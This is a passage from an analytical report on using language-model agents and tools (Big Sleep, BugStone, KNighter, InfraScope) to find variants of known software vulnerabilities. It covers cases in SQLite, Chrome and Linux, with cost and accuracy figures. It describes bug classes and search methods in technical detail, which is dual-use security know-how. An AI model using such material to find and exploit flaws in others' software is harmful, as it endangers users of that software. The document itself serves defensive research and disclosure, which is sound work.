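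The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and the developers fixed it the same day, before it had appeared in any official release.

### How well the label fits

"Variant analysis" is a reasonable description of the method, since the search began from a particular code change and the team asked for related flaws that were still unfixed. However, the team had argued for starting from a fixed vulnerability, while the seeds it used were recent commits with the trivial ones removed. It did not say that it had checked whether those commits fixed security bugs. According to the agent, the code before commit 1976c3f7 could have produced slow queries or wrong results, which are faults but not necessarily vulnerabilities.

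The flaw itself is harder to call a variant. The team described it as "only loosely related" to the changes in the seed. The seed dealt with how the query planner numbers conditions, while the bug was a mishandled column number in a function belonging to one virtual table. Both involve passing conditions to virtual tables and getting a number wrong, but they have little else in common. Zheng and colleagues would not count the bug as a variant, because they require the same root cause. Finding it was closer to what Stone called auditing the affected component more thoroughly. Project Zero pointed out that such finds are not uncommon in manual variant analysis, because understanding one bug often leads people to other problems.

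Recent commits may also be good starting points because they draw attention to new code that nobody has tested much, whether or not that code contains a variant of a known bug. An older copy of `seriesBestIndex` did not have the SQLite bug, and no official release contained it, so a recent change must have introduced it. That change would have given a reviewer a more direct lead than 1976c3f7 did, but Project Zero did not say whether that change was among the seeds.

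Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, calls it a key insight that language models are well suited to checking for new variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. Google's team had put this forward as a hypothesis. It may well be right, but the SQLite find is weak evidence for it because nobody has shown that the seed was a reported vulnerability.

### Why fuzzing had missed it

People had been fuzzing SQLite for years, and the query that triggers the bug is one short line, so Project Zero looked into why no fuzzer had found it. Much of the reason was how the fuzzing was set up and run. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, tested a build of SQLite without `generate_series`. An alternative setup used the older, unaffected copy of the function. Another configuration fuzzed the same command-line program that the agent had used, but hardly anyone seemed to run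 it.

The team ran AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, after making sure that the starting inputs contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL had not found the bug after 150 hours of processor time. The team then made the job easier, for instance by adding the necessary keywords to the dictionary AFL uses to build SQL inputs. Even so, AFL seemed able to find the bug quickly only if one of the starting inputs was very close to the crashing query.

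AFL is guided by code coverage, so it keeps an input that makes the program run code earlier inputs had not reached. Coverage was not a reliable guide to this bug because a condition on the start column and a condition on the rowid can run the same lines of `seriesBestIndex` with only a number differing. In that case, coverage doesn't show that the fuzzer is close to the bug.

This was a modest trial of fuzzing, since 150 processor-hours is less than five hours on a 32-core machine. The team also acknowledged that AFL is poorly suited to a language like SQL, because most of the inputs it produces are invalid and SQLite rejects them immediately. They thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

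The comparison is also one-sided, because the team reported how much computing the fuzzer used but not how much the agent used. It did not say how many commits it tried, how many times it ran the agent on each, or how many runs found nothing or raised a false alarm. An agent that finds such a bug once in ten runs is more useful than one that needs ten thousand, which would be more like a slow fuzzer. The team also did not report running the same search without a seed commit, so the experiment doesn't show how much the commit contributed.

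### The second SQLite vulnerability

Big Sleep's next widely reported find was also in SQLite, but the search for it began differently. In July 2025, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, announced in *A summer of security* that the agent had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a flaw that only attackers had known about. Walker said Google had predicted that attackers were about to use it, and believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt.

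The flaw is in how SQLite handles aggregate queries, which combine many rows into one result such as a sum or a count. Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, passed on the details from Google's technical advisory. SQLite gives each column that such a query uses an index number, and it was storing that number in 16 bits, where the largest possible value is 32,767. If a query referred to more columns than that, the number wrapped around and became negative:

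```
32767  ->   32767
32768  ->  -32768
```

SQLite then used the negative number as an array index, so it read and wrote memory outside the array. Legitimate queries rarely contain that many column references, but an attacker who can send queries to the database can easily generate one that does.

Both SQLite bugs result in a negative slot number, so someone using CSET's loose definition might call the later one a variant of the earlier. But their root causes differ: in 2024 a function failed to handle a special value, and in 2025 a number became too large for the space reserved for it. Google has not suggested that the first find led to the second.

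Google's statements suggest that Big Sleep started from a tip. According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat analysts had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not identify the vulnerability. They passed what the spokesperson called "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the vulnerability. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Joyce (2025), a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, said a human doing Big Sleep's job would have had to pore over two different versions of the source code. Perhaps the agent received two versions to compare, though Joyce may have been describing the work loosely.

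Google refused to give SecurityWeek more technical details for *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. The article noted that it was unclear what information Big Sleep had been given or how Google knew an attack was coming. SecurityWeek also found no reports of attackers exploiting earlier SQLite flaws. This does not contradict Google's account, but it leaves outsiders with little to check it against.

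Walker wrote that Big Sleep "discovered" the vulnerability, but the official register entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits the find to Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The entry also rates the severity as high, at 7.2 out of 10, whereas Walker had called the flaw critical.

On this evidence, the search was not variant analysis, because it did not start from a known and fixed bug. It was not open-ended discovery either, because the people running the agent knew that a flaw existed and that somebody had found a use for it, and they had at least some clues to what it was. Someone searching without such a tip doesn't know whether there is anything to find or when to stop looking.

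### Daily reviews in 2026

By 2026, Big Sleep and another Google AI tool, CodeMender, were running every 24 hours across all changes to Chrome's code, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). In May 2026, the two tools kept more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) describes how this works for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Once a day, the agent gets a prompt to review new commits and write a proof of concept for any bug it finds. In the 2024 SQLite experiment, the agent also started from recent commits, but it used them as clues to bugs that might remain elsewhere in the code. The V8 agent looks for bugs in the newly added code, which makes its work closer to ordinary code review than to variant analysis.

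V8 also offers a good test of the team's 2024 opinion about fuzzers, because Google has one built specifically for JavaScript engines. It is called Fuzzilli, and it runs continuously on the same code. Groß counted what each system reported from April to September 2026:

| | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities, without duplicates and reports that led to no fix | 45 | 37 |

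The leader changes twice from the top row of the table to the bottom. Big Sleep's total included many configuration problems with little effect on security, and Fuzzilli's count of vulnerabilities included many duplicates. Groß considers the last row the best available measure and calls the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep.

On these figures, the agent now finds more bugs than a target-specific fuzzer, though a difference of eight bugs is weak evidence. Groß could not compare the cost per bug because nobody had tuned either system for it.

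The two systems find partly different bugs. In the six months of reports, only 25% of the bugs overlapped. Groß thinks this count understates the overlap, probably because once developers have fixed a bug that one system reported, the other can no longer find it. Dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put the overlap at roughly 60%. Even by that estimate, a substantial share of the bugs could be found by only one of the two, and Groß recommends that software makers use both.

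Chrome's security team has built another bug-finding system that comes closer to what Project Zero had in mind in 2024. Its models can consult a knowledge base containing every CVE previously found in Chrome and the project's entire commit history, so any past fix could serve as a starting point. Early in 2026, before the team added the knowledge base, the system found a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. Google has not said how many of the system's later finds started from an old bug.

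## Why does a known bug make the next one easier to find?

Google's team gave Big Sleep a starting point to make its search less ambiguous. A seed can help in five ways, though few seeds help in all five. The ten-slot program, whose developers added a missing check to `save`, can illustrate each one.

### What a seed supplies

- A seed is evidence that this kind of mistake happens in this program. A searcher with no seed has to choose among hundreds of kinds of flaw, most of which the program does not contain. The fix to `save` shows that somebody on the project forgot to check a slot number, and the same person probably wrote other functions.
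- It yields a short list of places to look. Only some lines use a number to pick a slot, and a simple tool can list them. The searcher can skip everything else.
- It gives the searcher a precise condition to check. "Does the program compare `n` with both ends of the list before using it?" has a definite answer. "Is anything wrong with this function?" is much harder, and a searcher who finds nothing can't be sure of having looked hard enough.
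- It often comes with a test input to adapt. If `n = 12` crashed `save`, the obvious experiment is to send 12 to `save_label`. This saves working out from scratch how outside data reaches that part of the code.
- It shows what success looks like. A stray memory write may cause a crash, but a program that loads an attacker's file, as ms-swift did, can appear to work normally. Someone who knows how the original attack worked knows what to watch for.

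This help varied between the two SQLite searches. Commit 1976c3f7 gave Big Sleep a test to adapt and a part of the program to look at, but no condition that matched the bug Big Sleep found. The tip behind CVE-2025-6965 provided strong evidence that a flaw existed, but perhaps little else.

### The cost of a confirmed bug

A search for variants usually has two stages. A cheap check of many places produces some reports, and then a person or a more expensive test reviews each report. The average cost of a confirmed bug is:

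```
(places checked × cost per check
   + reports reviewed × cost per review)
÷ real bugs found
```

A known bug can reduce the work of finding another in several ways. It can narrow the search to a short list of places. It can also provide a precise condition to check for, which leaves the checker less to read and consider at each place and produces fewer false reports for somebody to review. A test input and a known sign of success make each report faster to review, since a crash can confirm in seconds what might take an hour to establish by reading. Evidence that the mistake occurs in this code also makes it more likely that there are real bugs to find.

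The formula leaves out the cost of understanding the seed. The searcher pays that once, however many places there are to check.

### One patch and 197 places

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, describe a system called BugStone that uses a single fix to search a whole program for the same mistake. Their main example is a patch from 2016 to a network driver in Linux. The driver called `create_singlethread_workqueue`, which sets up a queue for background jobs. If the machine is short of memory, this call fails and returns NULL, an empty memory address. The driver didn't check for that and could go on to use the empty address. Simplified, the patch was:

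```
  queue = create_singlethread_workqueue("nesewq");
+ if (!queue)
+     goto clean_up;
```

BugStone works in four steps:

1. It strips the patch of clutter such as email headers and links, and adds the whole function around the change, because a diff shows only a few lines.
2. A language model turns the result into a one-sentence rule. Here, the rule was that the call may fail and return NULL, so the caller must check the result before using it.
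3. A static-analysis tool lists every place in the kernel that uses the call. It found 197.
4. A language model reads the function around each place and judges whether it breaks the rule. People then review the places it flags.

The model flagged 10 of the 197 places. On review, 4 of the 10 broke the rule, and 3 of those 4 were bugs like the original.

The base rate, or the share of places with a real violation, was therefore 4 in 197, about 2%. Precision was 4 in 10, or 40%. The true base rate could be higher, because Wu and colleagues do not report reviewing the other 187 places.

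Without the model, a person would have had to review about 49 places for each violation found. With it, the person reviewed two and a half. To put a price on this, the check can borrow a figure from BugStone's successor, BugStone-E2E, which Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) describe in *The History Is the Detector*. It made 8,115 similar checks for about $161, or 2 cents each. Suppose also that a review takes an engineer 15 minutes and costs $25:

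| | Checks | Reviews | Cost per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews all 197 places | none | 197 × $25 | about $1,230 |
| The model checks them first | 197 × $0.02 | 10 × $25 | about $63 |

The checks cost $4 in total and the reviews cost $250. At prices like these, a more accurate model is worth far more than a cheaper one, because nearly all the money is spent reviewing the model's reports.

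### 22,568 reports from 135 rules

Wu and colleagues then ran the same search with 135 rules. They took most of the rules from fixes that earlier researchers had contributed to Linux, and the rest from groups of similar patches in the kernel's history. The rules are mostly simple, and 111 of them require the programmer to either check whether a call failed or undo an earlier step when a later one fails.

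BugStone listed 148,664 places where a rule might apply, and its model flagged 22,568 of them. Wu and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 400 flagged places and confirmed 246 violations, or 62%. If the sample is typical, about 14,000 of the flagged places are real violations.

Most of these 246 are probably not vulnerabilities. They include 85 type errors, such as storing a number in a variable that may be too small for it, and 80 leaks, where the program never releases memory or some other resource. Only 22 risked using an invalid memory address. The other 59 were a mixture, including code that merely runs slowly.

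Type errors and leaks can be serious, depending on where they occur. CVE-2025-6965, for example, came from storing a number in too few bits. But Wu and colleagues confirmed only that the code broke a rule, and they say the possible harm depends on whether anyone can reach the faulty code. Even the original workqueue bug takes effect only if the machine runs short of memory just as the driver sets up its queue.

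Some code also breaks a rule without being wrong. One function that BugStone flagged did not release its memory after a failure, but the functions that called it did. Maintainers said some start-up code leaves out checks on purpose, because a failure that early is unlikely. The 246 is best read as a count of violations of coding rules, and an attacker could exploit an unknown share of them.

### How much the rule helped

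To test BugStone on bugs with known fixes, Wu and colleagues collected 1,910 kernel fixes by researchers from 23 studies. Of these, 850 fell into 80 recurring patterns, each with at least two fixes. They used one fix per pattern as the seed and tested BugStone on the other 770. For each of these, a model judged the function before the fix and, separately, after it.

The test also included a version with no seed, in which the model received only the code and a request to look for bugs such as leaks and NULL errors. These are the results for Llama 4, the Meta model that Wu and colleagues chose for the kernel search:

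| What the model received with the code | Precision | Recall | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seed | 53.5% | 83.4% | 17.3% |
| A patch for a similar bug | 88.0% | 72.5% | 63.9% |
| The rule derived from that patch | 92.2% | 85.8% | 79.1% |

Pairwise accuracy is the strictest of the three measures. The model gets credit only if it labels the old version faulty and the fixed version correct, so random guessing would score 25%. Without a seed, Llama 4 scored lower because it labeled most functions faulty whether or not they were.

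The rule mainly reduced false alarms and hardly changed how many real bugs the model caught. Judging from the scores, the model wrongly flagged about 73% of the fixed functions when it had no seed and about 7% when it had the rule.

The false-alarm rate makes a large difference when real bugs are rare. Of the 197 workqueue places, at most 193 were correct. At a false-alarm rate of 73%, the model would have flagged about 140 of those, and reviewing them would have cost over $1,000 per real bug, not much less than having a person read all 197. At 7%, it would have flagged about 14. It actually flagged 6, probably because BugStone is more accurate than average on rules about checking for failure. Some of the 140 might have been real bugs of another kind, which the test would have counted as mistakes.

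The rarity of real bugs also largely explains why precision was lower in the kernel (62%) than on the test (92%). Half the functions in the test were faulty. In the kernel, the model flagged 15% of places. If its error rates were the same as on the test, only about one place in ten was faulty, and precision would be about 57%, close to the 62% that Wu and colleagues found.

The model did better with the rule than with the patch it came from, even though the patch contains more information. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the extra information, which can distract the model. Each check also takes more computation with a patch, because the average input was about 2,250 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 870 for a rule.

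All six models in the test improved when they had the rule. The pairwise accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of them, rose from 37.3% to 83.1%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much better at finding bugs without help, so the improvement may now be smaller.

### Why the same mistake recurs

A known bug helps find others only if the same mistake has happened more than once. According to Wu and colleagues, this depends on three factors: how many times the program uses the function or piece of code involved, how easy it is to misuse, and how consistently developers take the necessary precaution.

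Some functions are very easy to misuse. In Linux, `pm_runtime_get_sync` wakes up a device and adds one to a count of the code using it. Similar functions add to the count only if they succeed, but this one does so even when it fails. A programmer who follows the usual habit will write something like this:

```
if (pm_runtime_get_sync(dev) < 0)
    return error;    /* the count is now one too high */
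```

Liang He and colleagues found that this function had led to more than ninety bugs, although the kernel calls it only a few hundred times. That is a far higher rate than for the workqueue call, so anyone who learned of one such bug would have had good reason to check every other use. According to a review of their study, *One Simple API Can Cause Hundreds of Bugs* (2024), they analyzed 1,033 past counting bugs, drew nine rules from them, and used the rules to find 351 new ones, 240 of them confirmed. *Automatic Detection of Reference Counting Bugs in Linux Kernel Drivers* (2026) later reported 545 such bugs in the drivers of one kernel version, 424 of them previously unknown.

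Developers also confuse functions that do almost the same thing. *Understanding and Mitigating Twin Function Misuses in Operating System Kernel* describes over 500 patches to the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems for cases where a developer had picked the wrong function.

Bugs also spread when programmers copy faulty code, and a later fix to the original does not change the copy. These copies are the easiest variants to find because a tool can search for matching text, and researchers were finding many unpatched ones well before language models could help. Developers can also repeat a mistake when they write many similar modules. In llama_index, a toolkit for building AI agents, Dong and colleagues count more than 17 variants of one flaw across modules for different databases. Each lets an attacker insert commands into a database query.

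Large projects also tend to fix bugs one module at a time. Linux has separate maintainers for its many parts, and people who report a bug usually care about the part they were using. The kernel's history contains 16 separate fixes for unchecked uses of `create_singlethread_workqueue`, including the 2016 patch. Developers fixed the same mistake in a network switch driver on November 14, 2022, in an indicator light driver three days later, and in a Wi-Fi driver in February 2023. Fuzzing had found both of the 2022 bugs, but a fuzzer reports only the crash it hits, and the developers fixed only that. Despite all these fixes, BugStone found three more unchecked uses.

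The kernel is a favorable place to test variant analysis because it is very large, many people work on it, and it uses the same internal functions thousands of times. A small program by one careful author would have fewer repeated mistakes, so a known bug in it would help find fewer others.

### What a seed can hide

An incomplete fix can mislead someone searching for similar bugs. If the developers of the ten-slot program had patched `save` with only `if (n > 9) return;`, the function would still accept −1. A search rule based on that patch would flag functions that don't check for numbers above 9, but it would miss every function that has this check and still accepts negative numbers.

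The patch may also be some distance from the flaw, because developers often add a check well before the dangerous line. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues warn that a rule copied directly from such a change can detect the fix instead of the vulnerable code.

Even a good rule helps find only the bugs it describes. Of the 1,910 fixes they collected, BugStone's developers excluded 1,021 as out of scope. Some involved several parts of a program running at once, and others required understanding many functions together. BugStone-E2E has a much larger set of rules, but when its developers ran it on an old version of the image library Pillow, it never listed the locations of 14 of the 21 vulnerabilities found later, 8 of them because it had no rule for that type of flaw. Running the model again does not help with locations that are not on the list. Dong and colleagues likewise attribute most of their system's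 misses to a search that followed the original bug too closely.

A general search of the same code might have found some of these, so whether a seed saves effort overall depends on what the searcher would otherwise have done. A maintainer who has just fixed a bug and wants to know whether it occurs elsewhere loses little by ignoring other flaws, but someone looking for the most dangerous flaw in a program could miss it that way.

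### Experiments with and without a seed

The ideal experiment would give the same searcher the same code twice, once with a related bug as a seed and once without. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) ran a similar experiment with human reviewers in *Primers or Reminders?*. They asked 85 developers to each review one of two short Java programs, which contained two bugs of one type and one bug of another. About half the developers, chosen at random, saw a comment from an earlier reviewer pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type.

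The matching bugs in one program came from failing to check whether an input was null, which reviewers rarely look for, while those in the other were logic errors, which reviewers usually look for.

| Developers who found | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The second null bug | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| The second logic bug | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| The unrelated bug in the null program | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
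| The unrelated bug in the logic program | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment made a large difference for the null bugs, but the difference for the logic bugs was small enough to be due to chance. A known bug seems to help most when it draws attention to something the reviewer would not have thought to check. Several reviewers who missed the null bug without the comment said they normally assume the inputs are valid.

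In both programs, developers who saw the comment were slightly less likely to find the unrelated bug. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Spadini and colleagues conclude that the comments were helpful reminders rather than distractions. But with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in how often developers found the unrelated bug.

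No experiment isolates how much a known bug helps an AI system that has to search a whole program. BugStone's test comes closest, because it changed only the information in the prompt. But it gave the model each function to judge, so it measured how much a precise condition helps, not how much it helps to know where to look. It also used only bugs already known to have variants.

The test does help to rule out one simple explanation, that a seed merely makes a model more likely to flag any code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes experiments by Shahriar and colleagues in which eight models judged code that came with cues, such as a label calling it safe or vulnerable. The cues mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, and had less effect on how well they told faulty code from sound code. A test has to include both kinds of code to separate these effects, as *Words Speak Louder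 Than Code* (2026) also notes. If BugStone's rules had only made Llama 4 flag more code, its false alarms would have risen, but they fell by about nine-tenths.

Comparisons of complete systems don't isolate the effect of starting from a known bug. On an old copy of wolfSSL, an encryption library, BugStone-E2E found 33 of 64 vulnerabilities that the developers later disclosed, while three general-purpose systems found 22, 15 and 3. The systems used different models and methods, so the rules may account for only part of the gap. Dong and colleagues compared their system with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but gave both the same known bugs, so their comparison doesn't show how much those bugs helped.

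*CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, tests agents on the same code with different amounts of information. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), its difficulty levels differ only in what the agent is told about the bug it has to trigger. Depending on the level, this can include a description of the bug, details of the crash, or the fix itself. No level gives the agent a different, related bug to start from.

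## How well do current systems turn past fixes into new finds?

Programs that search for variants are older than language models. Early ones looked for copies of vulnerable code that had been patched elsewhere, and later ones looked for patterns of behavior. People still had to work out from each fix what to look for, but language models can now do much of that work. Systems built on them have found dozens of previously unknown flaws in Linux and in AI software. They also miss many, and the proof is much stronger for some of their finds than for others.

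### Searching for copied code

*ReDeBug* (Jang, Agrawal and Brumley, 2012) describes a tool that takes the lines a patch deleted, plus a few unchanged lines around them, and searches other programs for the same text, ignoring comments, spacing and capital letters. In eight minutes, it checked 376 security patches against an index of 2.1 billion lines of code and found 15,546 places that still had the unpatched code. The researchers later confirmed 145 real bugs. One patch had fixed the XML reader Expat by changing a single comparison, and 386 other places still contained the unpatched code.

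ReDeBug misses a copy if a variable in it has been renamed. *VUDDY*, by Kim, Woo and colleagues, avoids this by replacing variable names with placeholders before computing a fingerprint of the whole function. It would recognize a copy of `save` in which `n` had been renamed to `k`, but it would miss a copy with an extra line, because that changes the fingerprint.

Kim and colleagues made VUDDY this strict because developers often fix a vulnerability by inserting a single `if`, and a tool that tolerates extra lines may flag the fixed version too. In *MVP*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues compared 34,019 functions before and after security fixes, and in 91% of cases the two versions were more than 70% similar. Yet 35% of the vulnerable functions found in their evaluation were less than 70% similar to the original bug. A function that developers have already fixed can therefore look more like the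 bug than a real variant does.

The tool MVP derives one signature from a known flaw and another from its fix. It flags only functions that match the flaw's signature but not the fix's. The signatures cover only the statements connected to the change, so unrelated edits affect matching less. MVP found 97 new vulnerabilities in ten open-source programs, and 23 of them received CVE numbers. However, it assumes that each flaw lies within one function. According to *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024), false alarms on similar code that had already been patched also remained common in this kind of tool.

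Most of what copy matching finds is already known. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Recurring Vulnerability Detection*, collected 4,569 recurring vulnerabilities and tested five tools on them. Only 28% were identical to the original, and all five tools did worse on the 63% that had changed substantially. Their own tool, AntMan, reported 4,593 recurring vulnerabilities, of which 73 (less than 2%) were new and 4,520 were already public flaws that the affected projects had not patched.

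### Queries written by hand

An analyst can write a query that describes the mistake instead of relying on the text of the code. CodeQL, a widely used tool for writing such queries, turns a program into a database, much as Microsoft's response team did in 2018. A query for the ten-slot bug could search for every place where the program uses an outside number to pick a slot without checking it against both ends of the list. It could find the flaw in `save_label`, and even the one in the seat-booking program.

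Rules about how code behaves can find many more vulnerabilities than text matching. *VulPA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked 26 Java applications against rules derived from 34 CVEs and found 90 new vulnerabilities, with a false-alarm rate of 24%. Seven other tools, including ReDeBug and VUDDY, found a combined 13.

A query can follow only the connections that its author and the analysis tool allow for. For example, one that traces only direct function calls would miss the flaw in ms-swift. Writing a good query also takes specialist skill, so few fixes are turned into queries.

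### Checkers written by a model

*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a single Linux patch into a checker, a small program that plugs into an existing static-analysis tool. The model describes the bug, plans how to detect it, writes the code and repairs any compilation errors. KNighter then runs the checker on the code from before and after the patch. To pass, the checker must raise fewer alarms on the fixed version, which helps to catch checkers that detect the wrong thing.

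Once the checker exists, scanning takes mostly processor time. One of KNighter's seeds was a patch that added a missing check after `devm_kzalloc`, a call that reserves memory and returns an empty address if it fails. Linux uses this call more than 7,000 times. BugStone would have to run a model on each use, but KNighter's checker could cover them all without a model, and it found three new bugs.

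Another seed had fixed a network driver that released a device's memory and then went on using it. The resulting checker found the same mistake in the driver for a different network chip. Simplified, the code was:

```
free_netdev(ndev);            /* also frees dm */
if (dm->power_supply)         /* dm is still in use */
    regulator_disable(dm->power_supply);
```

Yang and colleagues tested KNighter on 61 patches covering ten types of bug. It produced valid checkers for 39 of them and kept 37 after trying to reduce false alarms. Sixteen of the 37 reported nothing. A model screened the reports from the rest and passed 90, of which 61 (68%) were real bugs. Writing the checkers cost about 24 cents per patch.

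The screening matters because only 7 of 79 sampled reports from the valid checkers were real bugs. The model discarded 50 of the 72 false reports and none of the real ones. Linux maintainers have little time to do this sorting themselves. Bai, She and colleagues (2026) found in *From Crash to Patch* that automated tools already report kernel bugs faster than maintainers can deal with them.

With another 100 patches, all for missing checks on empty addresses, KNighter's total reached 92 new bugs. Kernel developers have confirmed 77 and fixed 57, and 16 have CVE numbers. The bugs were 4.3 years old on average, and Smatch, a kernel checker written by experts, found none of them. This is strong evidence that the bugs are real and that people had overlooked them, but weaker evidence that they are dangerous. Yang and colleagues call all 92 critical, but the most common type was the empty-address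 error, which often takes effect only when the machine runs out of memory.

KNighter failed on 22 of the 61 patches. The model misidentified the bug in only 2 of those cases. In the other 20, it identified the bug correctly, but the detection plan or the code of the checker it wrote for the analysis tool was wrong.

*DNA* (2026), from the German security research center CISPA, describes a similar problem with CodeQL. The DNA system prompts a model with a CVE's details and the diff that fixed it to write a query that would find variants. With simple prompting, only 12.0% of the queries compiled. The others often failed because the model had invented functions CodeQL does not have. DNA corrects common mistakes automatically and returns other errors to the model with the relevant documentation. Across 54 runs on 11 CVEs, from projects including VLC, FFmpeg and React, this raised the share that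 compiled to 44.4%.

A query that compiles can still search for the wrong thing, so these percentages do not measure how well DNA finds bugs. Its most interesting result came from the React flaw of December 2025. The query narrowed the search to a few places in the code, including one that was previously unknown. The team reported that one to the project and received confirmation that it was technically valid, though this does not necessarily mean an attacker could use it.

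KNighter ran on o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Current models write code far more reliably, so a system built the same way today would probably fail less often.

### How InfraScope searches another program

KNighter looks for variants in the same project as the seed. Dong and colleagues wanted to use a known bug to find variants in other developers' programs, as in the LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift case. They first surveyed 688 open-source projects for training, running and connecting AI models, and collected 251 published vulnerabilities.

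Similar mistakes appeared in different projects. Nine vulnerabilities in five projects involved unsafe loading of model files, and 11 in seven projects let an attacker choose a web address for the server to fetch. But each group combines flaws of the same type in code with a similar purpose, which is a looser standard than Dong and colleagues' definition of a variant. The 251 vulnerabilities also came from only 18 projects, so we can't infer from the survey how often such mistakes recur.

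Their system, InfraScope, begins by describing the known bug in terms that could apply to another program. For LLaMA-Factory, the main points are:

- The attacker's data enters as the location of a model add-on, which a user supplies through the web interface.
- The data reaches `torch.load`, which can run code hidden in a file.
- Nothing checks that the file is safe to load.
- The parts of the program involved are those for the interface, training and model loading.

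The description does not require the same chain of function calls. A model also sorts the target program's files into modules by purpose, using a fixed list of roles, and CodeQL maps which modules call each other.

InfraScope then chooses programs similar to the one with the known bug. Ms-swift is a close match for LLaMA-Factory because both train models and organize the work in similar ways. Within each program, InfraScope ranks the modules in three tiers:

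1. Modules that do the same job as those involved in the original bug.
2. Modules that directly call a tier 1 module, or that a tier 1 module calls.
3. Everything else.

An agent works through the tiers in order. In ms-swift, it therefore soon reaches the code for training and loading models, where it can see the program put the user's text into a command that eventually loads the file. The agent keeps a record of the files it has finished and the ideas it has ruled out, because a long search produces more text than the model can consider at once.

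A second agent checks each suspected flaw. It reads the code to decide whether an attacker could reach the dangerous operation. If so, and if the program can be set up safely, the agent installs it in an isolated container and tries to write a working proof of concept.

### What InfraScope found and missed

Dong and colleagues tested InfraScope with 8 known vulnerabilities on 20 programs and compared it with Claude Code and Vulnhalla, which uses a model to filter the results of CodeQL queries. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, throughout, apparently even for Claude Code, so the test mainly compares ways of organizing a search.

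The last row of the table is the sum of a rough token cost at DeepSeek's official prices and the cost of human review, using the $25 per report assumed earlier for BugStone.

| | Claude Code | Vulnhalla | InfraScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs reported | 25 | 10 | 24 |
| False reports | 39 | 16 | 7 |
| Real bugs missed | 44 | 59 | 45 |
| Tokens used | 384.4 million | 14.7 million | 51.7 million |
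| Tokens per real bug | 15.4 million | 1.5 million | 2.2 million |
| Cost per real bug, with review | about $67 | about $65 | about $33 |

InfraScope's main advantage over Claude Code is that it raised far fewer false alarms while finding almost as many real bugs. It also used about a seventh of the tokens, but that saves little money. At DeepSeek's prices, all of Claude Code's tokens would cost about $65, while reviewing its 64 reports would cost $1,600.

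InfraScope still missed 45 of the 69 real bugs in the test, or 65%. Many of the misses were in GPT-SoVITS, a voice-cloning program with many separate ways for user input to reach a system command. InfraScope was limited to three rounds of inspection per program, and it used them up before opening the relevant files. When Dong and colleagues raised the limit, it reported those bugs after the eighth round, at about three times the cost.

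The true number of misses is uncertain. Even if none of their finds overlap, the three systems found only 59 real bugs, so at least 10 of the 69 must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from longer runs. There may also be bugs that no search found.

Every system had a seed in some form, so the test does not show how much having a seed helps. Claude Code's prompt included the known vulnerability's type and the path to the dangerous operation, and Vulnhalla had queries written for each vulnerability type. Dong and colleagues also chose known bugs from projects that had similar counterparts, which made variants more likely. Even so, some seeds helped far more than others. Twelve of InfraScope's 24 real finds matched the LLaMA-Factory bug, while one of the eight known bugs led to none.

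A working proof of concept did not always mean a real vulnerability. In the robot simulator IsaacSim, InfraScope flagged a feature that runs whatever code the user types into a notebook, but that is the feature's purpose, and the user is already authorized to use it. Dong and colleagues attribute most of the seven false reports to this kind of confusion about who is allowed to do what. They judged for themselves which reports were real, though the maintainers have since acknowledged 11 of the finds from the test and a further case study, and 4 have CVE numbers.

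The case study was on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. One known flaw let a command bypass a list of approved commands. Starting from this flaw, InfraScope found two related ones, then began searching irrelevant modules because its fixed list of roles did not suit the program. It found a third related flaw only after the researchers corrected a module's role by hand.

### From 19,325 CVEs to 1,033 rules

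BugStone-E2E draws on a much larger part of the public record than a few chosen bugs. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, at IBM Research, started from high-severity CVEs published between 2022 and 2026. They lost most of them along the way, because many could not be matched to an open-source project or to the commit that fixed them:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| High-severity CVEs | 19,325 |
| CVEs matched to an open-source project | 5,902 |
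| Fixing commits found and checked | 2,710 |
| Rules drawn from the fixes | 1,757 |
| Rules after merging those that overlapped | 1,033 |

Each rule lists the function calls to look for and explains what makes them unsafe. For example, 13 CVEs from different Python projects support a rule about outside text reaching an operating-system command without proper quoting. A rule like this can apply to an otherwise unrelated program in the same language that makes the same mistake.

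BugStone-E2E scans a program in stages, starting with the one that takes the least computation. Ordinary software lists the matching calls and discards those that are clearly safe. A small model judges the remaining calls one by one. Agents then build the program, run it, and try to trigger each flaw the model reported.

In 14 programs, the model judged 173,724 places and reported 2,933 of them. Three-quarters of the reports were in the FreeBSD operating system, and the machine-learning library PyTorch had the next most:

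| | All 14 programs | FreeBSD | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 2,933 | 2,189 | 295 |
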